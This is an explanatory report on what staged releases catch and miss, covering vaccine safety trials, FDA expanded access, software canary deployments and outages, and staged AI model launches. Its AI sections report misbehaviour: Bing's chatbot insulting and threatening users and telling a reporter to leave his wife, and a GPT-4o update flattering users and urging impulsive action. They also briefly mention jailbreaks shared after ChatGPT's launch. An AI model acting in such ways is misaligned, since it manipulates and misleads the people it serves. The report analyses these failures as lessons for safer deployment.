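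Nevertheless, because of the hint, the package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect, experts recommended monitoring for it, and officials added a search term for it to the national database of suspected vaccine reactions. The United States licensed RotaShield in August 1998 and recommended it for all infants. By July 1999 the database held 15 reports of intussusception after vaccination, and officials suspended use of the vaccine.

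Fifteen reports could not prove that the vaccine was responsible, because intussusception also occurs without it. Researchers therefore compared infants who had developed the condition with similar infants who had not. The odds of intussusception were about 22 times as high 3 to 14 days after a first dose (95% confidence interval 10 to 49). The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. The usual estimate of the risk is one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, although *Rotavirus Vaccines* (O'Ryan, 2017) gives a range from one in 4,670 to one in 9,474.

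Ordinary trials had little chance of establishing such a risk. Companies typically test a new vaccine on 5,000 to 10,000 people before licensing (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008, *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*). Among 10,000 infants, RotaShield would have caused about one extra case on average, and nobody could have told that case from the ones that happen anyway. The trials did help officials know what to look for. Officials had grounds to suspend the vaccine within a year, much sooner than the 4.2 years that the first safety event typically takes. It also helped that the condition is distinctive and tended to strike soon after a dose.

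Acting on the finding protected American infants from a small risk but may have led to more deaths elsewhere. Before rotavirus vaccines, the disease killed about one child in 293 worldwide (34 per 10,000) by the age of five, mostly in poor countries, O'Ryan reports. The vaccine's risk was one extra case of a treatable condition per 10,000. Many public health experts wanted to keep evaluating RotaShield in developing countries. But some of those countries were reluctant to test a product withdrawn in the United States, Yen and colleagues write, and the evaluations never took place. The two vaccines that replaced it worldwide became available only in 2006. Officials can therefore act promptly on a failure found at one stage without reducing the total harm.

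### Trials large enough to find the same harm

The makers of both successor vaccines had to show that their vaccines did not cause the same problem. Each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants. Merck tested its vaccine, RotaTeq, in the Rotavirus Efficacy and Safety Trial (REST), which enrolled about 70,000 infants in 11 countries and gave half of them a placebo. Heyse and colleagues, most of whom worked for Merck, explain the design.

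The trial had to stop quickly if the vaccine was dangerous, and otherwise run long enough to show that it was safe. A committee checked every suspected case of intussusception without knowing which infants had received the vaccine. After each confirmed case, a separate safety board learned which group the infant was in and decided whether the trial could continue.

The board's rule rested on simple odds. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by R, and the two groups are equally large, the chance that any given case comes from the vaccine group is

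R / (1 + R)

If the vaccine is harmless, R is 1 and each case is equally likely to come from either group. The board could recommend stopping once the split became so uneven that a harmless vaccine would produce it less than 2.5% of the time. Six cases, all in the vaccine group, would have been enough, because the chance of that is one in 64, or about 1.6%.

A second boundary was based on when cases had occurred after RotaShield. It compared cases in the vaccine group during the week after any of the three doses with cases in the placebo group over the whole follow-up period. These periods totaled 21 and 102 days, so if the vaccine were harmless, the vaccine group would have only 21 / (21 + 102), or 17%, of these cases. Three cases within a week of vaccination and none in the placebo group would have crossed this boundary.

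At the end of the trial, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for R had to be 10 or less. The designers expected about eight cases among 60,000 infants if the vaccine was harmless, and no more than four of those eight could be in the vaccine group to meet this limit. If the result was still unclear, the trial could add 10,000 infants at a time, up to 100,000 in total. It needed one extra 10,000 infants, but a trial of fixed size would have needed about 85,000 in total.

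Before relying on these rules, the designers simulated the trial 10,000 times for each level of risk. A harmless vaccine passed in 94% of the runs, and the trial wrongly stopped in the rest. A vaccine that raised the risk sixfold or more almost always stopped the trial. With the pattern of risk measured for RotaShield, the trial stopped early in 85% or 91% of the runs, depending on which study supplied the pattern.

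The rules depended on researchers detecting cases. Staff contacted every family 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants, a level of monitoring that few product releases match.

REST found a similar risk of intussusception in both groups, and the trial of the other successor, GSK's Rotarix, also found no link. After licensing, however, researchers found that both vaccines cause it. O'Ryan puts the rate between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000. Even a well-run trial could miss a risk this small. At one extra case per 50,000 infants, the 35,000 vaccinated infants in REST would have had 0.7 extra cases on average, with an even chance of no extra cases.

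Even whole countries can be too small to measure such a risk. *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* (Leino, Ollgren and colleagues, 2016) studied about 240,000 first doses of RotaTeq and estimated one extra case per 96,000, but the confidence interval ran from one in 54,600 to no extra risk. Estimates from other studies ranged from one in 14,000 to one in 199,000.

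Hospital records alone would have misled the Finnish researchers. In those records, intussusception at two months of age was nine times as common after vaccination began as before. When Leino and colleagues checked the medical charts of 45 recent cases, they rejected 13. Most parents had received a booklet that mentioned the condition, which may have led more of them to take their children to hospital. In the United States, the database that had collected 15 reports about RotaShield collected 160 about RotaTeq by September 2007. That was no more than expected from the background rate, although the reports clustered in the first week after vaccination.

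This time, officials weighed the harm against the benefit and kept the vaccines. Yen and colleagues compare the two for all the children born in one year, up to the age of five:

| Country | Rotavirus hospital stays prevented | Rotavirus deaths prevented | Hospital stays for intussusception caused | Deaths from intussusception caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 11,551 | 663 | 41 | 2 |
| Brazil | 69,572 | 640 | 55 | 3 |
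| United States | 53,444 | 14 | 35–166 | 0.1–0.5 |

### Rollouts designed to test a suspected harm

Health authorities can also continue testing after licensing by introducing a vaccine in a few regions first. India did this with its own rotavirus vaccine, ROTAVAC. The main trial included only 6,799 infants, too few to detect a small risk of intussusception, so a national advisory group recommended monitoring during a phased rollout in three states. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* (Bhandari, Antony and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

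The researchers monitored 35 hospitals between December 2015 and July 2019, while clinics in the study areas gave about 494,000 first doses. They compared how often infants fell ill in the 21 days after a dose with how often the same infants fell ill at other times, and adjusted for age. This method needs no unvaccinated control group, which is useful when most infants get the vaccine. The researchers planned for at least 80 cases among vaccinated infants, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting a fourfold increase in risk after the first two doses.

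The hospitals supplied 104 such cases. Only three had begun within 21 days of a first or second dose, and none in the first week, when the risk from other rotavirus vaccines is highest. The estimated risk after these doses was 1.56 times the normal level, with a confidence interval from zero to 5.28. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the vaccine did not increase the risk, but the interval is too wide to prove that. But the condition is so rare at the age when infants get these doses that even the upper limit amounts to only about one extra case per 400,000 doses.

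A larger pilot tested RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine, in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi. An earlier phase 3 trial in about 15,000 African children had shown that the vaccine prevented many cases of malaria, but also raised three safety concerns. In the older of the trial's two age groups, 21 vaccinated children and one child in the control group developed meningitis, although there were just twice as many vaccinated children as controls. Cerebral malaria, which affects the brain, was more common among vaccinated children, and deaths were more common among vaccinated girls. Since the researchers had compared many outcomes, any of these differences could have been due to chance. European regulators gave the vaccine a favourable opinion in July 2015, but the World Health Organization (WHO) wanted a pilot before recommending it widely.

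The pilot was designed to investigate the three concerns. The organisers divided the chosen regions into 158 areas and randomly selected half to introduce the vaccine in 2019 while the rest waited. Researchers then compared hospital admissions and deaths in the two sets of areas. By April 2021, about 650,000 children had received at least one dose. Meningitis and cerebral malaria were no more common in the areas with the vaccine, and the vaccine's effect on deaths was similar in girls and boys. Admissions for severe malaria fell by about a third. WHO recommended the vaccine for wider use in October 2021.

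Peter Aaby and other researchers criticised the pilot in 2020, arguing that two years was too short to settle the question about girls' deaths. Other critics objected to the delay. More than six years passed between the favourable opinion and WHO's recommendation, while malaria killed several hundred thousand African children a year. The drop in severe malaria means that the delay harmed children in the areas that waited.

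The argument for the pilot is that launching everywhere at once would have left no comparison areas. If reports of meningitis had come in, officials would have had no quick way to tell whether the vaccine was the cause, and RTS,S might have been withdrawn, as RotaShield was. This justifies the time spent vaccinating and comparing, but it is a weaker defence of the rest of the six years. Nearly four of them passed before the first child in the pilot received a dose, and those years produced no evidence about safety.

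### Access outside trials

Under expanded access, the FDA also lets some seriously ill patients take unapproved drugs outside trials if they have no comparable treatment and cannot join a trial. The FDA's figures make this look like a very safe form of early release. In slides about its experience from 2005 to 2014, the FDA counts 10,939 requests, nearly all of which it allowed. The requests involved 1,033 commercial drug development programmes. The FDA put only two of those programmes on hold because of a serious adverse event in a patient with expanded access. One hold was partial, and the FDA eventually lifted both.

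This is good evidence about whether expanded access endangers a drug's development, which is the question that interests drug companies, but much weaker evidence that the drugs were safe. The FDA examined requests for single cancer patients and found that it had received annual reports for only about 15% of them. It also reviewed 100 letters that doctors had sent when a patient's treatment ended, and found the information "generally not useful". A typical letter might say that the patient had stopped treatment because the disease had progressed, without listing any side effects.

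Nobody knows how many people took the drugs, either. About 96% of the requests that the FDA reviewed from 2012 to 2015 were for single patients, but one group programme can cover hundreds of people. According to GAO, the FDA doesn't count the patients in group programmes. Without that count, nobody can calculate the rate of adverse events.

Patients in expanded access are also often close to death, so their doctors expect serious events whether or not the drug does harm. A heart attack in an 80-year-old reveals almost nothing about a drug unless the FDA can compare many such patients with others who did not take it. Expanded access has no control group, and GAO found that the FDA therefore makes little use of the resulting safety data when deciding on approvals. In a few cases, the data did reveal rare side effects that trials had missed.

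There is also an innocent reason for the small number of holds, which is that many expanded access programmes start late in a drug's development. In *Availability of Investigational Medicines*, Puthumana, Miller and colleagues (2018) studied 92 drugs that eventually won approval and found that 70% of the programmes had begun within six months before or after the company applied for approval. By then, trials had exposed most of the common and severe side effects. The study covers only registered programmes and successful drugs, so its findings may not hold for drugs that failed.

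The two holds are therefore consistent with the drugs being safe, but also with a fair amount of unnoticed harm. An AI developer that gives a model to selected partners and hears of no serious incidents is in a similar position if it has not arranged for the partners to report what happens. Better reporting is possible even when patients are very ill. An organised study gave 793 patients expanded access to dinutuximab, a drug for a childhood cancer. The FDA considered the study's safety data when it approved the drug, and the label now describes them.

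## What do gradual software rollouts catch, and what do they miss?

Software companies stage far more releases than drug companies do. By 2015, Facebook's engineers were changing the site's settings thousands of times a day, and in 2023 its parent company, Meta, ran more than 30,000 automated release processes. Computers log every step, so these companies can count how many bad changes were stopped at an early stage and how many got through.

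Changes cause many of the incidents in large online services. Google reports that new code or settings trigger most of its incidents. In *Fail at Scale* (2015), the engineer Ben Maurer found that Facebook had fewer incidents at weekends, although people used the site just as much. In one six-month period, the only two weeks without an incident were the week of Christmas and a week when staff were writing performance reviews.

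### How a canary deployment works

Engineers first decide how much traffic the new version will receive. They know least about it at the start, so Google recommends that they begin with a small stage and judge it by the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. Later, larger stages can reveal subtler problems. A common plan at Meta updates 1% of a service, then 10%, then all of it (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, *Conveyor*, 2023).

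The engineers also need a control group that still runs the old version. Comparing the service before and after the change is simpler but riskier, because people use a service differently on Mondays and Sundays. A control group that runs at the same time as the canary removes this problem, but its machines and users should be similar to the canary's. Otherwise, a few slow computers in the canary may look like a fault in the new version. The two groups often share a database, and if the canary slows it down, both groups get worse and the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore advises checking the results against fixed limits as well.

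Google suggests comparing no more than about a dozen measures, starting with those that best reflect problems users would notice. Each additional measure adds another chance of a false alarm, and engineers who see too many false alarms start to ignore the checks or turn them off. The Meta service that runs the code for the company's web pages relies mainly on fatal errors, unavailable copies of the program and the rate at which it writes error messages. Some services also track users' behaviour. A change of settings at Facebook can fail its test if people who receive it click on noticeably fewer links than people in the control group.

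The next step is to wait. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) reports that a configuration change spent about ten minutes in canary tests, for example on 20 servers and then on a cluster of thousands. At Meta in 2023, half of all deployments of ordinary services took less than about 40 minutes, but one in a hundred deployments of the largest services took more than two days. The metrics have to suit the length of the wait. If a canary runs for 30 minutes and engineers look at errors over the past hour, they will blame the new version for errors that happened before it started.

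Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when engineers check once will raise one about 19% of the time when they check ten times at equal intervals and stop at the first bad result. Sequential tests avoid this problem, and Netflix has published several for its own releases.

A simple sequential test resembles the stopping rule in the RotaTeq trial. Suppose the canary and the control group receive equal traffic, and engineers want to detect a doubling of the error rate. If the two versions are equally good, each error has a one-half chance of coming from the canary. If the new version fails twice as often, the chance is two thirds. The engineers keep a score that starts at 1, and they multiply it after each error by the ratio of the two probabilities:

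- for an error in the canary, (2/3) / (1/2) = 4/3
- for an error in the control group, (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

If the versions are equally good, the score stays at 1 on average, because 1 is the mean of 4/3 and 2/3. A score with this property has at most a one-in-20 chance of reaching 20, however long the test runs. The engineers can therefore check the score after every error and stop the release if it reaches 20, with false alarms in no more than 5% of harmless releases. On average, the score reaches 20 after about 55 errors if the error rate has doubled, and after about 14 if it has risen tenfold.

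A company can undo a bad release fastest if it has kept a full set of servers running the old version, because it only has to redirect the traffic. Meta finds this too expensive, since one of its services runs on more than half a million machines. It instead replaces the software on each machine, and has to replace it again to go back. Facebook's engineers also often install new code with the feature switched off, then turn the feature on for a growing share of users and turn it off instantly if something goes wrong.

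### How many bad releases the stages stopped

Microsoft has published some of the best figures on what staging catches. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitors releases across Azure, the company's cloud service. The system's main task is to work out which change caused a failure. This is hard because Azure has more than 300 deployments a day, hardware fails all the time, and about 45% of server clusters receive several updates on the same day.

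Gandalf uses the past 30 days to forecast how often each kind of fault should occur, and flags a fault when the count is more than four standard deviations from the forecast. To find the update responsible, it compares the faults before and after each update reached the affected machines. The score for an update is

S = Σ wᵢ × log[(Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1)]

B is the number of faults in the 72 hours before the update. Pᵢ is the number in each of four periods after it, ranging from the first hour to the whole time since. The weights wᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so faults in the first hour count most. A period raises the score only if it contains more than twice as many faults as the 72 hours before the update. Gandalf also rules out an update as the cause unless it had reached about 80% of the machines with the fault. Finally, it uses the number of machines and customers affected to decide whether to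 stop the release.

Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf, a system that monitors software rollouts on Microsoft's Azure cloud, caught 155 critical failures in updates to server software. About 92% of its alarms were correct, and no bad update caused a major outage. It stopped 99.2% of the releases it flagged before they reached general production, and the rest soon afterwards.

Gandalf also monitored more than 1,200 regional releases of the services through which customers manage their virtual machines. It raised 39 alarms, 37 of them correct, and missed two real faults. Li and colleagues report a recall (the share of real faults caught) of 99.8%, but by their own counts Gandalf caught 37 of the 39 real faults, or about 95%. The 99.8% seems to be the share of all releases in which Gandalf did not miss a fault. That share would be high even for a much worse system, because most releases are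 harmless.

Better monitoring also made releases faster. Before Gandalf, managers collected evidence and approvals by email. Gandalf cut the time needed to update all of Azure by more than half.

Meta's results come from three weeks in 2023. Grubic and colleagues counted the deployments that failed, most often because of a bad health check, and the completed deployments that developers later reversed or patched. They also counted the deployments that a person let continue after a health check reported a problem.

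| Type of software | Deployment failed | Finished, but later reversed or patched | Health warning overruled by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary services | 5.4% | 0.92% | 11.5% |
| Largest services | 6.2% | 3.14% | 41.3% |
| Machine-learning models | 14.3% | 0.012% | 0.0025% |

Out of 1,000 deployments of ordinary services, about 54 failed and about nine finished but needed correction later, a ratio of about six to one. For the largest services, the ratio was only about two to one. These ratios are rough estimates of how well the stages work, because some deployments failed for reasons other than a fault in the new version, and developers sometimes reverse a good release, for instance after a quick test. The table also excludes faults that nobody noticed.

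Deployments of the machine-learning models failed more often than any others, yet developers reversed or patched almost none of those that finished. The health checks may have caught nearly every fault, or some faults may have gone unnoticed. A model that makes slightly worse predictions may not cause errors or crashes, and its developers may replace it with the next version without ever deciding that it was faulty.

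The table also shows that developers overrule a great many warnings on the largest services, because they set strict limits where a mistake would affect so many people. More than a quarter of these services wait for a person to approve the final stage, partly because no setting of the health checks keeps both false alarms and misses low.

People sometimes overrule warnings that are correct. At Microsoft, Gandalf stopped an update at an early stage, but the team responsible insisted that the update hadn't caused the failures and continued the rollout. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and this time the team investigated and found that the update had caused them. By the time customers complained, the team had already released a fix. According to Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, an unofficial summary of the work by Tang and colleagues, an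 engineer at Facebook ignored a failed canary test and the change then caused crashes.

Both companies' figures come from the people who built the systems, and neither company released similar changes to everyone at once for comparison. Still, it's hard to believe that 155 critical failures would have done as little harm if Microsoft had updated all its servers together. The navigation company Waze is more modest, Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis*. It estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users notice, so it needs other protection against the rest.

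### Changes that skip the stages

Many companies stage new code carefully but send new settings or data everywhere at once. Surfing Complexity's *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (2021) suggests that engineers have put more work into making code changes safe. It also tentatively suggests that settings may be harder to stage because they more often apply to a whole system.

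After the ten minutes of canary tests at Facebook, a settings change took about 15 seconds to reach hundreds of thousands of servers on several continents. Without those tests, a mistake would have reached all of them before anyone could react.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file of detection rules to Windows computers running its software, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike released new versions of the software in stages, and customers could choose to receive them later, but it sent detection rule files to everyone at once. It withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed could not start up properly to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

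A canary would almost certainly have caught this fault, because the computers crashed soon after they loaded the file, and crashes like that are obvious without statistical analysis. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a random 1% of computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A small first stage would have been especially valuable because rollback was so difficult.

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's web traffic, had two outages of this type within three weeks. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the length of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. The software that read the file failed because the file exceeded its limit. Cloudflare produced a new version of this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network without a canary. Websites that relied on Cloudflare showed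 error pages for about three hours, and some problems lasted almost three hours more.

The database change was itself gradual, which made the outage harder to understand. While only part of the database had the new permissions, some versions of the file were good and some were bad, depending on which part had produced them, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers at first suspected an attack. A staged rollout makes the cause of a failure easier to find only if engineers can see which users or machines have received the change.

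The second outage, on 5 December, lasted about 25 minutes and affected roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Its engineers were gradually introducing a protection against a newly discovered security flaw. An internal testing tool did not work with it, so they turned the tool off through a system that changed settings across the network within seconds. Turning the tool off exposed an old error in the code. After the November outage, Cloudflare had begun to build staged releases for such settings but had not finished.

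These outages are evidence against incomplete staging, not staging itself. A company remains exposed if the stages on its fastest route to users are weak or missing. Engineers are under the most pressure to use that route in an emergency, when they are also most likely to make mistakes.

### Faults that stay hidden until later

A gradual rollout doesn't catch a fault that nothing triggers during the rollout. In May 2025, Google added code to the system that checks whether requests to its cloud services are authorised and within their quotas. Google introduced the code region by region without any trouble, because the faulty part ran only on a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet. On 12 June, somebody added one with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the code crashed in every region.

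Google's engineers found the cause within about ten minutes and switched off the faulty code within 40. But in one of the largest regions, so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded a database, and recovery took nearly three hours.

Google's two-week staged rollout produced almost no exposure to the fault. Billions of requests succeeded, but none ran the faulty lines, so the rule of three could not be used to infer a low failure rate from them, as it normally could. The engineers could have caught the fault by trying the code with a blank policy in one region, by keeping the code switched off at first and enabling it in stages, or by releasing the policy in stages.

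A fault can also appear shortly after the health checks finish. On 29 October 2025, Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that directs web traffic to customers' sites, failed for more than eight hours. Two versions of Microsoft's control software had together produced incompatible settings for some customers. The settings went through the usual stages and passed every check because the servers didn't crash until some minutes after receiving them. By then, the system had saved the bad settings as its most recent working copy, which engineers would normally use to recover.

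A longer wait would have caught the problem in Azure Front Door, but no wait is long enough to catch every fault. Li and colleagues describe a network update that crashed computers between 24 and 72 hours after it arrived. Gandalf found the cause because it checks for problems on two schedules. It analyses the first hour around each deployment within minutes, which catches most catastrophic problems, and keeps analysing a 30-day period to catch slower ones. A release does not have to pause for those 30 days, since Gandalf can stop it at any point if evidence of a problem accumulates.

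Faults that take time to appear become harder to trace as other changes arrive. In another case, a faulty update deleted a folder on Azure's servers, but nothing failed until a customer installed an update that used the folder. Gandalf wrongly attributed the failure to the customer's update. muratbuffalo's *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2016), a blog review of the work by Tang and colleagues, suggests that ten-minute canaries may also miss a program that gradually uses up memory, or one that works well itself but harms another service.

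Longer stages also delay fixes, because fixes arrive in new releases. Before a widely reported Facebook outage in 2014, engineers had found the fault that caused it and written a fix, but the fix went unused for two months because nobody released a new version of the software. Meta now requires its teams to release regularly, and 96% of services do so at least once a week.

### Faults that appear only at full scale

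Grubic and colleagues found that most failed deployments had failed either very early or very late in the rollout. Early stages exposed many of the obvious errors, but some faults, such as a slight loss of speed, became visible only after most of the service was running the new version.

A gradual rollout can miss a capacity problem because the service has spare capacity in the early stages. Suppose a new version needs 30% more computing power per request, and a service normally uses 80% of its capacity. If 5% of the machines get the new version, total demand rises only to about 81%, which a system that can shift work between machines can easily handle. When every machine has the new version, demand reaches 104% of capacity and the service fails. Engineers can still catch the problem at the 5% stage if they compare processor use on the two groups of machines, but not if they look only at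 errors.

*Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration* (2020) describes a real case in which a settings change passed a canary on a small test cluster with no dramatic symptoms. In production, the change made the system record detailed information about every request from every user. This overloaded the web servers and the databases behind them, and the service went down.

Overload can also continue after its cause has gone, which researchers call a metastable failure. For example, a service might be able to handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receive 700. A brief fault slows it down so much that requests time out and the programs that sent them send each one again. The service now receives up to 1,400 requests a second, and spends much of its time answering requests that have already timed out. It stays overloaded after the fault disappears, until engineers reduce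 the traffic or stop the repeated requests.

If the same fault affected a canary with 5% of the traffic, it would add at most 35 repeated requests a second, which the other machines could easily handle. The canary would slow down briefly and then recover fully. Engineers might reasonably conclude that the service recovers on its own, but after a full release it would not.

Small stages do not always limit the harm, either. Maurer gives the example of a new feature that only 1% of users have. Requests to it normally take a millisecond, but a fault makes them take a second. If other requests still take a millisecond, the slow 1% will use about ten times as much server time as the other 99% combined, and everyone's requests may start to fail. For this reason, Facebook tests a new feature on a small number of servers before offering it to 1% of users.

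Grubic and colleagues recommend updating one whole region midway through a release. Because many of a region's services depend on one another, this reproduces full load in one place while the rest of the world still runs the old version. Meta can take this risk because it designs its services to survive the loss of a region. A company with only one region would have to rely on artificial traffic, which Google warns may not reproduce how real users' behaviour changes over time.

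### Why drugs and AI models are harder to stage

Canary releases work best when faults appear quickly. Most catastrophic failures at Azure appear within an hour of a release, while the first major safety event for a new drug typically comes more than four years after approval. A software company can therefore learn from several stages in a day and still finish the release that week. Drug regulators would not benefit similarly from adding a few short stages, because many harms take too long to develop.

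Software companies can also choose at random which users get a new version and monitor both groups automatically. Drug trials make similar comparisons at great expense, but these usually end when the drug goes on sale. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers could continue them indefinitely, but it is hard to know what to compare. A server crash produces an error report, but when a model gives dangerous or subtly wrong advice, the server records a successful response. In 2025, Anthropic took weeks to trace several technical faults that had made its Claude models' answers worse.

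Most online services are easy to roll back, although CrowdStrike's outage showed that some software is not. The developer of a hosted AI model can usually restore the previous version easily, but this does not undo what the new version has already done, such as deleting a user's files or explaining how to make a weapon. Developers cannot roll back a model once they have released its weights openly.

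## What have staged AI releases found before they reached everyone?

AI developers have described individual failures in their staged releases, but they have published few counts to compare with the 155 critical failures that Microsoft's monitoring caught in eight months. The known cases also look worse than average, because a fault that a company quietly fixes during a small release seldom becomes public. This makes them a poor basis for estimating how often staged releases work, though they are still a good way to learn why stages fail.

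### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in fluent English. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company worried that people would use it to produce fake news in bulk. At first, OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November. Anyone could download each version once it was released, and a few research groups got the larger ones early.

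These groups mostly studied how much harm the model could do. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories it generated on a ten-point scale. The three larger versions scored about 6.1, 6.7 and 6.9, so the version OpenAI had released by August was already almost as credible as the largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that GPT-2 could generate extremist text consistent with a chosen ideology, according to OODA Loop, a security news site.

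In its final report that November, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is weak evidence that there was none, because the company could not see how people used the copies they downloaded. Holding back the largest model until the last stage also did little to limit access to models of that size. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own model of the same size, which cost an estimated $50,000 to train.

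The nine months gave researchers time to prepare. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's text. But no flood of fake news came before the full release or, as far as anyone knows, after it, so the case can't show whether the stages would have revealed one.

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3. In June 2020, it began offering the model as a service to a limited group of developers and researchers, which let the company see how they used it. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had designed its rules and monitoring mainly for risks such as political disinformation, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

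The service also let OpenAI test its cap on the length of GPT-3's answers. The company had set the cap because people who ran influence operations had often written long articles by hand. A pilot with a small number of customers showed that the cap had little effect on violations. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, might be the greater risk.

OpenAI changed its monitoring in response, and it ended the waitlist once it was more confident it could detect and deal with misuse. Of the early AI releases, this one comes closest to a tiered release that worked as intended. But the evidence is limited, because OpenAI gives no rate of misuse and cannot count what it missed. It also admits it was slow to deal with some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy.

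When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, users were sharing jailbreaks within days. Limited access to GPT-3 could hardly have revealed this problem, because the original model had not been trained to refuse requests, so users had little to get around.

### Bing Chat

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft admitted people from a waitlist, which more than a million joined in two days. Within about a week, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a reporter for The New York Times, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

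Microsoft found that the chatbot tended to go wrong in conversations of 15 or more questions, far more than most people need for a search. Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions on 17 February, then raised the limit in steps over the following months.

The failure appeared quickly in the preview, and Microsoft acted on it before opening the chatbot to everyone in May. A million three-question conversations might have revealed nothing, because the length of conversations mattered more than their number. So the five-question limit in effect began a second tiered release, in which Microsoft gradually allowed longer conversations.

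Smaller tests may have revealed the problem earlier. Microsoft was testing a chatbot code-named Sydney in India and elsewhere, and in November 2022 a user complained on the company's support forum that it was rude and would not accept correction. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in India without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI, and that the board had heard of strange behaviour and had not stopped the wider launch. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used an OpenAI model, then acknowledged that a small test had used one without the board's prior review.

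It is unclear whether the user in November had used the same model that Microsoft launched in February, or whether anyone who could have delayed the launch read the complaint. If nobody did, Microsoft missed a failure that a user had already reported.

### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had, with an updated version, and by Friday everyone had it. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, a failure known as sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

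OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update did well on the usual tests of the model's behaviour. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users while the rest kept the old one, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI's checks before launch did not include a test for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update.

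A larger A/B test would not have helped. People often like flattery, so a sycophantic model can get better ratings than an honest one. OpenAI had also trained the update on a new signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which it believes contributed to the problem, and it judged the A/B test partly by the same buttons. The test therefore favored a model that had learned to please users, and adding more users would only have strengthened that result.

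By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The quick rollback ended the episode in less than a week, but nearly all of ChatGPT's users were exposed. If OpenAI had held the release at 1% of users for the same three days, about a hundredth as many people would have used the sycophantic version. But OpenAI would have had to recognise the problem just as quickly, and it had not done so during the A/B test. Users in that test may not have known that their model had changed, and a few scattered complaints are easier to miss than many at once.

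OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also plans to add an opt-in stage to some releases, in which volunteers give direct feedback. This stage is well suited to catching sycophancy because volunteers can explain what is wrong with an answer, which they can't do with a thumbs-up button.

### Claude's quality faults

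Users also noticed before the developer did when Anthropic's Claude models got worse in August 2025. At first the complaints looked like normal variation, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts. In Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company traced them to three separate faults in the systems that run the models:

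- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version with much longer inputs.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.
- Also from 25 August, new code exposed an old fault in the software that shortlists likely next words. It sometimes dropped the likeliest word of all. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

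Anthropic tests its models on benchmarks, has engineers try changes by hand, and releases changes to small canary groups first, but none of these checks caught the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the tests did not show the decline that users saw. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. With the third fault, the same request could succeed once and fail the next time. Each fault affected different models and servers at different rates, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

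The first fault amounted to an accidental canary deployment, affecting about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for 24 days without anyone tracing it. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers misrouted more of them, and the share peaked at 16% two days later. Complaints jumped, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change. The low exposure had limited the harm for more than three weeks, but it had not helped anyone find the fault, because nobody was comparing the misrouted requests with the others.

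Even a small share of misrouted requests can affect many people. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The harm was also concentrated, because if a user's first message went to the wrong server, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

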